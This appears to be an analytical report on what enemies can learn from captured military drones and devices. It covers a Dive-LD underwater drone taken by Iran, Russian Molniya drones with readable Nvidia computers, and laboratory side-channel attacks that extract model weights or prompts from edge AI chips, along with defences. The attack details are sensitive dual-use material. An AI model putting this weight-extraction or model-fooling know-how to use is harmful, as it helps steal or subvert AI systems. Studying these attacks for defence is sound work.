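After the RQ-170 came down, President Barack Obama asked Iran to return it, and Iran refused. Former vice president Dick Cheney argued that Obama should have ordered an air strike to destroy it on the ground. Anduril responded more calmly to losing the Dive-LD. The company called the vehicle "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk in places where some will be lost. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that this one had already worked for thousands of hours over several months. In 2024, the company had announced plans to raise production from 12 vehicles a year to 200.

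A low price makes a lost drone cheaper to replace, but it does not limit what the enemy learns from it. Suppose that each mission has a probability p of ending in capture and that a new vehicle costs V. Over n missions, the owner can expect to spend n × p × V on replacements. The enemy, however, needs only one vehicle to study the design, and the probability of capturing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the owner of a fleet of Dive-LDs could expect to spend $2.5 million on replacements over 100 missions, and the enemy would have a 63 percent chance of capturing at least one vehicle. Over 500 missions, that chance would be more than 99 percent.

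The more freely commanders risk cheap drones, the more likely an enemy is to eventually take one apart. The policy works only if designers have also kept valuable secrets out of the drones, or can change those secrets after a loss. That is harder when several products share technology. Experience with the Dive-LD has informed the design of Ghost Shark, a larger and more capable underwater drone for the Australian navy, according to TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*.

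Expiring authorisation works badly for an underwater drone like the Dive-LD, because permission that lasts for a ten-day mission could still be valid when the enemy captures the drone. Erasing the key when the power goes off would not solve this, because a drone can lose propulsion while its battery still works. Iran's embassy in Ghana joked that the Dive-LD was "still blinking" when the Iranians picked it up. The joke is weak evidence that the drone still had power, but designers should plan for the enemy to capture a drone intact and switched on. A tamper sensor in such a drone would at least have the electricity it needs to erase the keys.

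### Official reassurance

Hawkins gave his assurances the day Iran announced the capture. By then, Central Command could know which sensors it had installed, but not what Iranian engineers would manage to read. His published remarks did not cover the drone's control software, stored routes or credentials.

The assurance of "no sensitive data" does not rule out survey records, which can be useful to an enemy without being secret. Luckey said that the vehicle had provided "significant value for months", and Hawkins said that it was surveying waters in support of current operations. American forces had been guiding merchant ships along the coast of Oman, and a record of where the drone had surveyed could help Iran work out which routes the US considered important. It is not publicly known whether the vehicle still held such records. The computers on the spy plane in 2001 contained files from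 earlier missions that the crew did not know about.

The US Navy has sometimes acted quickly to recover drones with little secret equipment. In 2022, Iranian forces seized two Saildrones, small unmanned surface vessels, in the Red Sea. The drones were unarmed and taking unclassified photographs, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022), but the Navy intercepted the Iranian warship and got them back the next day. Earlier that week, it had sent a patrol ship and a helicopter to stop the Iranians from towing away another. The Navy evidently thought the drones were worth recovering, although it may have been defending its property and its right to operate there more than any secrets.

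There was no known rescue of the Dive-LD. TWZ inferred from its intact capture that American forces had completely lost track of it. If so, they would have had little hope of reaching it with an order to erase itself. Alternatively, commanders may have decided that it was not worth a strike.

Officials stressed how hard it would be to exploit the RQ-170's data and technology, and there is still no public proof that Iran read most of the data. But Iran built a useful aircraft just by copying the drone's shape. A copied hull or wing eventually appears in public, where analysts can recognise it. If Iranian engineers read the Dive-LD's software or recover a working credential, they have every reason to keep it secret, so the lack of news since September is weak evidence that they failed. The US would be safer if it assumed they will succeed, revoked every credential the drone carried, and changed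 any software or AI model whose exposure would endanger the rest of the fleet.

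## Russian attack drones whose AI computers could be read

Iran has had little reason to reveal what its engineers read from the American drones. Ukraine has been more open about Russian ones, partly because what it finds in them helps it argue for tighter sanctions. Its investigators have described the hardware and software of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. They examined the Molniya closely after one killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

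### The petrol station attack

The drone was one of about six flying towards a petrol station without transmitting radio signals. It failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). A 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, died.

The New York Times reported the investigators' findings on 24 August. According to Meduza's summary of that report, *NYT* (2026), the investigators examined wreckage from the fatal drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. Some of the drones had failed to explode and were largely intact. They contained cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator.

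The computer's contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could view the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course. They could also read its code, which they said showed what kinds of target the system would recognise and attack. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the code contained templates of targets, including propane tanks. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) adds that the system recognised petrol station infrastructure more generally.

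The investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that the software then chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts thought these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". That phrase slightly overstates the drone's autonomy if an operator chose the petrol station, although nobody approved the final target.

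It is less clear which drone the readable computer came from. Ukrainian officials linked it to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, but Meduza points out that this drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. The Times reporters photographed the computers in two wrecks that officials showed them. If the code came from an unexploded drone, it is still good evidence of how these Molniyas worked, but weaker evidence about the Zaporizhzhia drone, because Russia had been testing the system in the area since May and may have loaded different versions on different drones.

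### What a chip proves and what code proves

By the time of the attack, Ukrainian investigators had been finding the same Nvidia computer in Russian weapons for more than a year. Their public findings vary a good deal in how much they reveal about the software:

| Weapon with a Jetson Orin | Radio link | Public findings about its software |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | Mobile-phone modem in some examples, apparently none in others | Investigators inferred its functions from its parts and behaviour |
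| Shahed-136 attack drone, MS series | Radio modem | Investigators inferred its functions from its parts |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Not public | The computer may indicate the use of AI |
| Molniya attack drone | None | Investigators read code and terrain images |

The V2U first appeared in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a 128-gigabyte drive for storing terrain images. The article's photographs suggest that the Russians altered the design over time, which would help explain why only some V2Us had a link for a pilot.

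Ukrainian forces shot down an MS-series Shahed near Sumy, and military intelligence published a 3D model of its components, according to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera*. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, citing a Ukrainian general, reports that the MS001 version has a thermal camera and a spoofing-resistant satellite antenna in addition to the Jetson. The MS001's radio modem can send data back to the operators and communicate with other drones.

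A chip on a circuit board shows only that the weapon could have run AI software. The same computer can clean up video for a human pilot, compare the ground with stored pictures, follow a target that an operator has marked, or choose a target by itself. When Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced the discovery in the S-71M, it said only that the computer "may indicate" the use of AI.

The missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone chooses its own targets either. DroneXL acknowledges that an old-fashioned autopilot can fly to fixed coordinates without an operator, but argues that such a drone wouldn't need a Jetson. However, it could use the Jetson and a camera to navigate by terrain images when jamming blocks GPS, without ever choosing a target.

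A V2U's behaviour also does not reliably show whether software or a pilot is controlling it. In May 2025, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at vehicles outside a parcel office and people at a market. The drones had different colours on their wings, apparently so that they could recognise one another. Software could have controlled the attack, but a V2U with a working modem could also have had a pilot.

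Readable code that names propane tanks is much better evidence, because a drone doesn't need to recognise propane tanks to navigate. The code shows what the developers wanted the software to find, but not whether they had switched that function on for a particular flight or how often the software mistook something else for a tank. To measure its errors, investigators would have to run the recognition system on test images, and they would need its weights if it is a neural network.

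### Did Ukraine recover the weights?

No public source reports that Ukraine recovered model weights from any of these weapons. The accounts of the Molniya mention terrain images, code and target templates, but journalists may be using "code" loosely for everything on the computer.

If the Molniya used a neural network, Ukraine could probably have copied the weights. The drone had no radio link, so it had to carry its whole model, and the investigators could read other files on the same unencrypted computer. But a crash can damage some files and leave others readable. "Templates" could also mean stored pictures that the software compares with the camera's view, a simpler method that may not need learned weights. However, when Beskrestnov reported another Molniya without an antenna on 3 July, he wrote that Russia was using the V2U to train a neural network.

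That remark suggests that the two drones may share software. If they do, Ukraine could learn about the V2U from a captured Molniya, even without an intact V2U. Ukraine would have good reason to keep quiet about recovering the weights, since Russia might retrain the model sooner if it knew.

### What Ukraine gained

Ukraine's air defenders learned which objects the drones were looking for. Local officials told The New York Times that the autonomous tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, though they did not know why. Some of this was obvious from the damage: Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 drone strikes on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July. From the code, defenders can also learn which targets the software recognises, which they cannot tell from the strikes alone because a pilot may have picked the target. This gives the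 city a better idea of which objects to move, screen or disguise.

This knowledge may soon be out of date. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them. Ukraine could track any fixes by comparing computers from successive attacks, but only while the computers remained readable.

The recovered code is also evidence of responsibility. Code for finding propane tanks would make it harder to believe a Russian claim that the explosion was a navigation error on the way to some other target. Outsiders still have to rely on Ukrainian officials, who described the code to reporters but do not appear to have published it. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were Jetson Orins, but this verifies only the hardware. According to Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in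 Russian Drones and Missiles*, the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence that the story was false but did not rate it because it lacked primary evidence.

Jackson, a lawyer, adds that to prove a weapon chose its own target, an investigator needs to know about the human chain of command as well as the software. In this case, the code does not show who chose the petrol station and decided to launch a drone that nobody could call back.

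Ukraine also learned about Russia's suppliers, mostly from the hardware. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that military intelligence used V2U parts to identify the Russian company Khimevraziya and the Chinese companies Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology as key suppliers. The Jetson came on a Chinese company's circuit board. These names are leads for sanctions officials and customs investigators, but they do not prove that a company knew where its products would end up.

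A manufacturing date can narrow the search further. Dovhaniuk reports in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* that the S-71M's computer dates from March 2025. Nvidia had stopped selling directly to Russia three years earlier, so the missile's makers could not have taken the computer from stock bought before sales ended. Nvidia responded that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels", according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.

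Russian companies have obtained more than $108 million worth of Nvidia products through intermediaries since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Companies Obtain $108 Million in Nvidia Products Despite Western Sanctions*. That total covers all kinds of Nvidia products, most of which may be unrelated to weapons. In November 2026, Ukraine's public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons had 6,377 records, nine of them for Nvidia parts. Each record describes a type of component rather than an individual weapon, so the database can't show how many Jetsons Russia has used.

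Encryption would have protected the code, the terrain images and any model, though perhaps not indefinitely against a laboratory that specialises in breaking into protected chips. It would not have hidden the suppliers or the manufacturing date.

### Why the makers may have left it unprotected

Nobody has published the Russian developers' reasons for leaving the computers readable, but several are plausible. An attack drone is supposed to destroy itself, so they may have relied on the warhead to destroy the computer. That plan fails when the warhead doesn't explode, as happened with some Molniyas.

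The Molniya's origins may also help explain why its computer could be read. CSIS says that civilian engineers and volunteers developed the drone at the "garage" level, and that the state later financed and mass-produced their design. Developers who are still changing the software after each attack would find encryption a nuisance, and adding protection later is expensive, as GAO found with American weapons.

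Encryption software costs little for each extra drone, but if a soldier has to load the key before launch, a mistake can leave the drone unable to read its own software. If, hypothetically, such mistakes grounded one drone in 50, the owner would launch 2 percent fewer drones to protect the software on those that fail to explode.

The developers may have judged that the software was not worth encrypting. Russia's repeated attacks were already revealing its interest in petrol stations, and Ukraine has its own pictures of its terrain. Encryption would be more worthwhile if the same model flew on the V2U or on an expensive missile. It would also be more worthwhile if the Russian authorities cared about leaving evidence of how the drone chose civilian targets, but so far they do not seem to have cared enough to encrypt it.

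Ukraine faces a similar choice. Its forces are testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, where Russian engineers can collect the ones that fail.

### A drone that nobody can call back

The Molniya has no control link for Ukraine to jam. Ukraine can still jam its satellite navigation, if it has any, but the stored terrain images are meant to keep the drone on course. Because the drone uses no control signals and transmits no video, radio receivers can't detect it by looking for either. Defenders have to find it by other means and then shoot it down or stop it with a physical barrier.

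The Russian operators also give up control. They can't divert the drone or abort the attack if they discover after launch that people have gathered beside the target. Nor can they disable the drone after a failed landing. The MS001's modem could in principle carry such commands, but it also gives Ukraine a signal to detect and jam.

A timer that erases the drone's key would work without a link. It suits a one-way attack drone such as the Molniya especially well, because the Molniya flies once, for a predictable time, whereas an underwater vehicle such as the Dive-LD has to work for days and then return. The Molniya could erase its key soon after the latest possible impact, with little risk of disabling a drone that was still useful. The timer would not stop the drone from attacking the wrong target.

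### The law on captured AI

Russia could not expect the law to stop Ukrainian engineers from examining its captured drones. In the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), Samuel White, a researcher in military law at UNSW Canberra, argues that a state may extract and reverse-engineer the model in a captured weapon, just as it may take apart a captured radar. He leaves open whether a captor that retrains the model and puts it into a different weapon has created a new weapon, in which case it would have to review whether using it was lawful.

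The right to seize and study the drone seems secure, although White's treaty references do not fully establish it. He cites Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which lets an army occupying enemy territory take state property that is useful for military operations, but Ukraine recovered the Molniyas in its own city. Ukraine can rely more directly on customary law, which has long allowed armies to keep equipment they capture in battle. White notes that scholars disagree about the legal reason for this right, but not about whether it exists.

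He also cites Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, which defines the objects that armed forces may attack. The article helps to show that an enemy drone is a military object, but it contains no rule about copying software, so White is extending the law from hardware to software by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the provisions he cites do not forbid a state to study the contents of a weapon that it lawfully holds. However, unlike the owner of a captured tank, the owner of a copied model still has the original.

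White's argument about legal review has firmer support. Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state to assess a new weapon when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. A captured weapon can be new to the captor even if its original owner has used it for years, so the duty may arise before any retraining. The article does not specify how much a weapon must change before it needs another review. White's concern is most convincing when a captor trains a model to attack different targets, and less so for a minor update. The duty also varies by country, because Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, while the United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it.

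The small models on today's drones generally have fixed weights, so a captured copy stays the same until somebody retrains it. White sometimes writes as though military models keep learning after capture.

Reviewing a captured model could still be difficult, because the captor may have the weights without the training images or the developers' test results. If Ukraine wanted to reuse a model from a Molniya, its engineers would have to test whether it could distinguish a military fuel depot from a petrol station.

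## Laboratory attempts to extract model weights from edge computers

Ukraine's investigators could read the Molniya's computer because nobody had encrypted its contents. If a model's weights are stored unencrypted, a captor can get an exact copy by copying a file. That file usually also describes the network's structure and may include labels, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI models in smartphones. In a target-recognition model, the labels are the names of the things it has learned to find.

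In 2021, Sun and colleagues found that 41 percent of phone apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025). They could extract the models from 66 percent of the apps that did. Encryption often fails because an ordinary processor can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them before it runs the model, which leaves a readable copy in the phone's memory. A drone that decrypts its model at start-up has the same weakness. However, the figures from Sun and colleagues are five years old and come from phone apps. Huang and colleagues also note that custom encryption and unusual AI software can make extraction much harder.

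Even if the owner has encrypted the storage and stopped the captor from reading the memory, the chip must still calculate with the weights. Those calculations have physical effects that the captor can measure.

### How a working chip leaks

A chip processes numbers with tiny switches and uses a little energy whenever a switch changes. Some numbers change more switches than others, so the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Since the 1990s, researchers have used these variations, known as a side channel, to recover cryptographic keys. The effect of a single weight is faint compared with everything else happening in the chip, so researchers record the chip running the model many times on different inputs and use statistics to separate the weight's effect from the noise.

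Weight extraction works very well under easy conditions. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight from a network of only 67 weights running on a small microcontroller. They succeeded 99 percent of the time with 171 measurements, each a recording of one run of the model, and every time with 263 or more. They had first taken 50,000 measurements on the same board while it ran known weights. A captor would have to do that on a second device of the same type, which might leak slightly differently. The microcontroller ran at about 7 megahertz, roughly a hundred times slower than the graphics processors in Nvidia's Jetson computers, which also do many calculations at once.

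### The Jetson experiments

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) described the first physical side-channel attack to recover weights from a graphics processor. Earlier attacks on such chips had revealed only the network's structure. The researchers tested two small Jetson computers, including the Orin Nano, which belongs to the same family as the computers in the Molniya and the V2U.

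| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time to record the measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to prepare them for analysis | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The researchers recovered only a tiny fraction of their target, a version of the image-recognition network EfficientNet, because it has millions of parameters. At six minutes per weight, one computer would take more than 11 years to extract a million weights. But the work is easy to divide, and a thousand computers could finish it in about four days. Horvath and colleagues concluded that they lacked the resources to extract a whole model, but that a state or a wealthy company would have them.

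That conclusion depends on the deeper layers being about as easy to extract as the early ones, and on the Orin Nano they were harder. Past the first layer, the attacker generally has to guess four weights together, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The researchers lacked the computing power to continue.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could open the device, practise on an identical one and observe the model running on many inputs. A captor with a working drone and a good laboratory could probably do all this. The attacker must also know the model's design, meaning the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. When the researchers told Nvidia about the weakness, the company acknowledged it and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices, which an army can't do once the enemy has the drone.

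A captor who does not know the model's design may be able to recover it through a side channel too. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *TPUXtract* on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip. *TPUXtract* describes recovering each layer's type, size and other settings, but not the weights, so it doesn't show that anyone can copy a trained model from that chip. NC State, the researchers' university, reports that they disclosed the weakness to Google.

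In March 2026, some of the BarraCUDA researchers reported another, more efficient attack on the Orin Nano in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). It targeted Tensor Cores, the parts of the processor built for multiplying tables of numbers, where modern AI software does most of its work. The earlier study had not tested them. The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a network running on these units. They needed about 100,000 measurements on average, compared with about 300,000 for 8-bit weights in the 2023 experiments. But the test network had only two layers, and the researchers still described extracting a full model as a challenging problem, largely because of the computing it would need.

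The same study found that a processor's emissions can carry traces of the weights as far as 100 centimetres, even through glass. That experiment used a powerful desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, rather than a Jetson, to run a small language model. The researchers assumed they already knew the seven weights next to the one they wanted. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked near the top of a list of 5,106 candidates. Horvath and colleagues call this a proof of concept that is "not yet practical" to exploit. Measuring from a distance matters little to a captor, who can put a sensor against the chip. If the technique improved, it would matter more for a field computer still in its owner's hands.

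### Why whole models are harder to extract

Three of the researchers behind both Jetson studies also contributed to a much more sceptical paper, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath et al., November 2026). It points out that earlier work had recovered weights only from toy networks or from the first layers of larger ones. Those tests often used random weights instead of trained ones. In some, the researchers supplied the correct values of earlier weights while they recovered the next one, so mistakes could not build up. A captor would have to recover trained weights, which is harder, and would not have the correct earlier values.

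To find out whether the basic approach could work on a whole trained model, they simulated an attacker with perfect equipment, who sees the chip's leakage with no noise at all. They then counted the measurements needed for a copy as accurate as the original, and compared the results with an attack on AES, a standard cipher:

| Target | Layers | Size | Noise-free measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
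| AES cipher | 1, for comparison | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | About 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are image-recognition networks of similar size, but ResNet-18 was at least ten times harder to copy. The difficulty seems to depend mainly on the number of layers. An approximate copy of VGG-11's second layer took 500 measurements, the third layer took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attack on ResNet-18 still failed after 200,000 measurements and more than $5,000 of computing.

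Weights in deeper layers are harder to extract because a network discards information as it works. A classifier may reduce thousands of different pictures of lorries to the single answer "lorry". The numbers that reach its later layers vary less from picture to picture, and many are always zero. An attacker learns about a weight by watching how the chip's behaviour changes with the input, so a weight that always receives nearly the same input reveals very little. A cipher is easier to attack in this respect because its designers make the data look as random as possible.

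Rounding also makes weights harder to recover. Many networks store numbers in a 16-bit format that becomes less precise as the numbers get larger. Between 8 and 16, for example, the format can only represent values about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8, the chip rounds the result back to 8 whether it adds 0.002 or 0.003. Two different weights can therefore have the same effect on the total, and the attacker can't tell which one the chip used.

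Those results were for noise-free measurements, and even a little noise raised the number needed about a hundredfold. The researchers then estimated a realistic noise level from the BarraCUDA results and simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet. With more than 12 million measurements, they recovered exactly only about a third of the first layer's weights and fewer than 2 percent of the second layer's. Recording that many measurements is feasible, since the BarraCUDA attack needed up to 20 million. But if the first layer is this hard and the difficulty multiplies with each further layer, longer recording and better sensors are unlikely to be enough. Qaiss and colleagues think extracting a full model in practice would take new techniques.

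Their results suggest that the 2023 estimate of what a state could do was too confident, at least for models in this number format. However, they did not test models that calculate with whole numbers, which they say might be easier to attack. This gap is significant for drones because developers often convert models to 8-bit whole numbers to make them run faster and use less memory. Both studies of the Orin Nano attacked weights in that form. Nobody has published a side-channel extraction of a complete, realistic model from a Jetson in either format.

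### Exact and approximate copies

A captor may not need to recover every weight exactly. A simulated attack on an eight-layer classifier used 5,000 measurements to produce a copy that matched the original's 84 percent accuracy, although many of the copy's weights were slightly wrong. Recovering the exact weights could take more than 150,000 measurements for simple networks.

Approximate copies work because networks tolerate small errors. Many layers turn every negative number into zero, so a result of −3 that should have been −2 makes no difference to the next layer. Rounding hides a weight's exact value from the attacker, but it also removes errors, which makes the exact value less important. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80 percent of the running totals were correct again within a few additions.

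Qaiss and colleagues found that even part of a model can help a captor. They kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest from scratch. The more layers they recovered, the fewer labelled pictures they needed to come close to the original model's accuracy. This could save a captor a good deal of work, since labelled pictures from the battlefield are hard to collect.

Copies can also help an enemy fool the original model. Researchers can alter a picture very slightly so that a model misidentifies it, and a picture designed to fool a copy often fools the original. In the simulations, pictures designed with a partial copy succeeded more often when the copy contained more of the original's layers. An imperfect copy could therefore help an enemy design better decoys or camouflage. But the experiments used small digital pictures, and a pattern painted on a tank has to work from many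 angles and in changing light.

A captor who can still run the model may not need its weights to fool it. Huang and colleagues describe researchers who collected the outputs of phone apps, trained substitute models on them, and used the substitutes to find pictures that fooled the apps. Extracting the weights is more useful to a captor who wants to reuse the model.

A captor also has less to extract if the owner adapted a model with published weights. A common way to adapt a model is to train only a small set of additional weights, and Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker would then have to recover only those.

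### Prompts that leak from language models

A language model on an edge device can leak its user's questions as well as its weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights. They trained recognition software on recordings of 50 words related to health and privacy. The software then correctly identified, 97 percent of the time, which of the 50 words the model was producing.

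Words missing from the training recordings were much harder to identify. The correct word was among the software's top 100 guesses, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, in 67 percent of cases, but its first guess was almost never right. The researchers also tried to reconstruct what the user had typed, and recovered the keyword in 88.7 percent of 1,024 prompts. However, every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by a single word, which is a much simpler test than reconstructing a soldier's free-form question about enemy positions.

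Laboratory conditions also made the attack easier, because the researchers kept the processor at a fixed speed and the device signalled when the relevant calculation began. They did not test graphics processors such as the Jetson's, which they expect to be harder to attack.

This leak is mainly a danger while the owner is still using the device, and an enemy would have to put a sensor very close to it. The emissions stop when the calculation does, so a captor can't recover earlier questions from a switched-off handset unless the handset stored them. A captured drone could still leak its stored orders if it ran them through a language model each time it started up.

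### Defences and their costs

Encrypting the stored model files, known as encryption at rest, adds the least overhead of these defences. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that decrypting an 8-gigabyte language model took about 0.9 seconds on a small computer comparable to a phone. A drone's narrow model would usually be much smaller, so the delay at start-up should hardly matter.

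Encryption at rest can also stop side-channel attacks on the weights, because these attacks require a device that can still run its model. A drone that loses its key in the crash can no longer decrypt the weights, so it can't run the model. If the drone stores its own key, the captor can run it in a laboratory for weeks and take as many measurements as the hardware survives.

A drone that comes down with its power on may still have the key and the decrypted weights in memory. To protect them, designers can put the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor meant to hide code and data from the rest of the machine. Running a large model there used to be very slow, because the protected part often could not use the device's AI accelerator. On the hardware that Wang and colleagues tested, the main processor alone took 164 seconds just to read a prompt of about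 400 words.

The design lets the protected and unprotected parts of the machine share the accelerator. Compared with an unprotected model, it lengthened the wait for the first word by 5.2 to 28.3 percent on average, depending on the model and task, and slowed later words by 1.3 to 4.9 percent. Many owners could accept such delays. But the design protects the model against hostile software, and its makers explicitly excluded side channels and physical attacks on the memory chips, so it isn't meant to stop a captor with an electronics laboratory. Arm's TrustZone, which the design uses, does not encrypt memory. Researchers have also stolen attestation keys from other trusted execution environments.

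Some designers save time by putting only the most sensitive weights in the protected area and lightly scrambling the rest. Huang and colleagues report that one attack recovered the private weights of language models protected this way, with help from the published models they were based on. An owner who adapts a published model therefore can't rely on light scrambling to hide the changes.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, describes several other schemes that lock a model so that it works only with a secret held in a particular device. Such a lock can stop a captor from running a copied file on another computer, but the captor already has the device that holds the secret. Watermarks, which help an owner prove that a copied model was stolen, are even less useful in war, because an enemy army is unlikely to care about such proof.

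Half of the proposed defences in the review were against the theft of models or other intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the papers on attacks dealt with such theft. About a third dealt with inputs that fool a model, and the review found no defence against these. An army that protects its weights perfectly could still lose the use of a model if the enemy learned how to fool it.

Defences against side channels tend to slow the device or require new hardware. Designers can shuffle the order of the calculations or mix random numbers into them, which makes the emissions harder to connect to particular weights. Horvath and colleagues warned in 2023 that this slows the device, which may make it too slow for real-time use. Metal shielding doesn't slow the chip. The Kraken researchers expect it to stop leakage at a distance, but it helps much less against a captor, who can remove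 it. It also adds weight, which shortens a small drone's flight. Shielding makes more sense for a computer in a command post.

The TPUXtract group has also proposed a defence for chips already on the market. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of each layer, with different weights that do the same job, and had the device choose one version of each layer at random on every run. An attacker's measurements then mix the effects of several weights. For example, a network with three versions of each of its ten layers has 59,049 possible combinations.

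On Google's Edge TPU, this defense changed accuracy by less than 1 percent and pushed the leakage below the usual detection threshold in most but not all of a network. However, the model's size and running time grow with every version added. In some layers, the chip has to calculate all the versions and discard every result but one. A drone with a small battery and a fast-moving target may not have the energy or time for that. The researchers tested whether they could still detect a leak, which is a strict standard, but a captor might find a different kind of attack that they did not test.

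### Keeping the best model in a data centre

Keeping the best model off the device protects its weights from all these attacks, but the device then depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. The weights still need protection, but the owner has far more control over the place where they are stored.

In a 2024 study based partly on interviews with 32 experts, RAND examined how AI companies could protect the weights of their most advanced models against attackers as capable as hostile states, and proposed five levels of security. Much of the study's reasoning depends on conditions that do not hold for a captured drone. The largest models take up terabytes, which gives a company a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them over a network. A drone's model may fit on a memory card, and the owner is not there to notice when the captor copies it.

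A company can let staff and customers use a model without letting them read its weights, because it controls the computers in between. It decides who enters the building and can investigate when something looks wrong. On a captured device, the enemy controls everything around the chip. According to RAND, even in a company the model's design is harder to protect than its weights, because the design is much less information and more people need to know it. Military designers would be wise to assume that the enemy knows the design and to rely on keeping the weights secret.

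A captured handset with a working credential could still send questions to the remote model. An enemy who collected enough answers could train an imitation of that model, as researchers have done with phone apps. But the owner can limit how many questions each device may send and watch for unusual ones, even before anyone reports the loss.

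## Captured tablets, phones and biometric scanners

In August 2023, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that Russian military intelligence had used tablets captured on the battlefield to try to enter the Ukrainian armed forces' system for exchanging combat data, and that it had blocked the attempt (Romanenko, *Russian secret services try to penetrate operation planning electronic system*, 8 August 2023). According to the SBU, the hackers wanted to spread malicious software and abuse the tablets' existing access. Although the maps stored on a captured tablet soon go out of date, a working login gives the enemy access to maps that Ukrainian soldiers are still updating.

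### Tablets captured at the front

The SBU blamed Sandworm, a hacking group run by Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Illia Vitiuk, the head of the SBU's cybersecurity department, said in NPR's *Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations* (2023) that the Russians had planned the operation for a long time and that some hackers had moved closer to the front to steal tablets. SBU investigators found nearly ten samples of malicious software, at least some of them on the devices. Neither the SBU's announcement nor the interview explains what first alerted the investigators.

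Some of the software collected the settings of Starlink terminals, which connect Ukrainian units to the internet by satellite. Vitiuk thought these settings could help the Russians locate particular units, and that the Russians might have learned something about "hundreds" of devices. Once Ukraine knew what the software collected, it could move the troops at risk.

It is unclear how far the hackers got. The SBU said it kept them away from sensitive information, while NPR reports that early detection prevented "full access", which does not rule out partial access. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian hackers target Ukrainian military's mobile devices for combat plans theft*, relaying a CNN report, also describes the outcome as unclear. The SBU had an interest in presenting the hackers' operation as a failure, but no public evidence shows that anyone got from a captured tablet into the central system.

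Three weeks later, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of the software, which they called Infamous Chisel. Their announcement, published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), also attributes the software to Sandworm. The announcement describes a campaign against Android devices used by the Ukrainian military but does not mention captured tablets, so the claim about captured tablets comes from the SBU.

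According to CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (2023), the software copied passwords, keys, and files from chat programs and applications specific to the Ukrainian military. It also recorded the device's location, searched the local network for other machines, and let the hackers control the device remotely. Much of this would have been pointless if the hackers had wanted only the contents of a tablet they already held.

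The software began copying files as soon as it ran and repeated this every ten minutes for some files and about once a day for others. Cutting off an infected tablet after an hour would therefore have stopped later thefts but not the first.

### Signal accounts on captured phones

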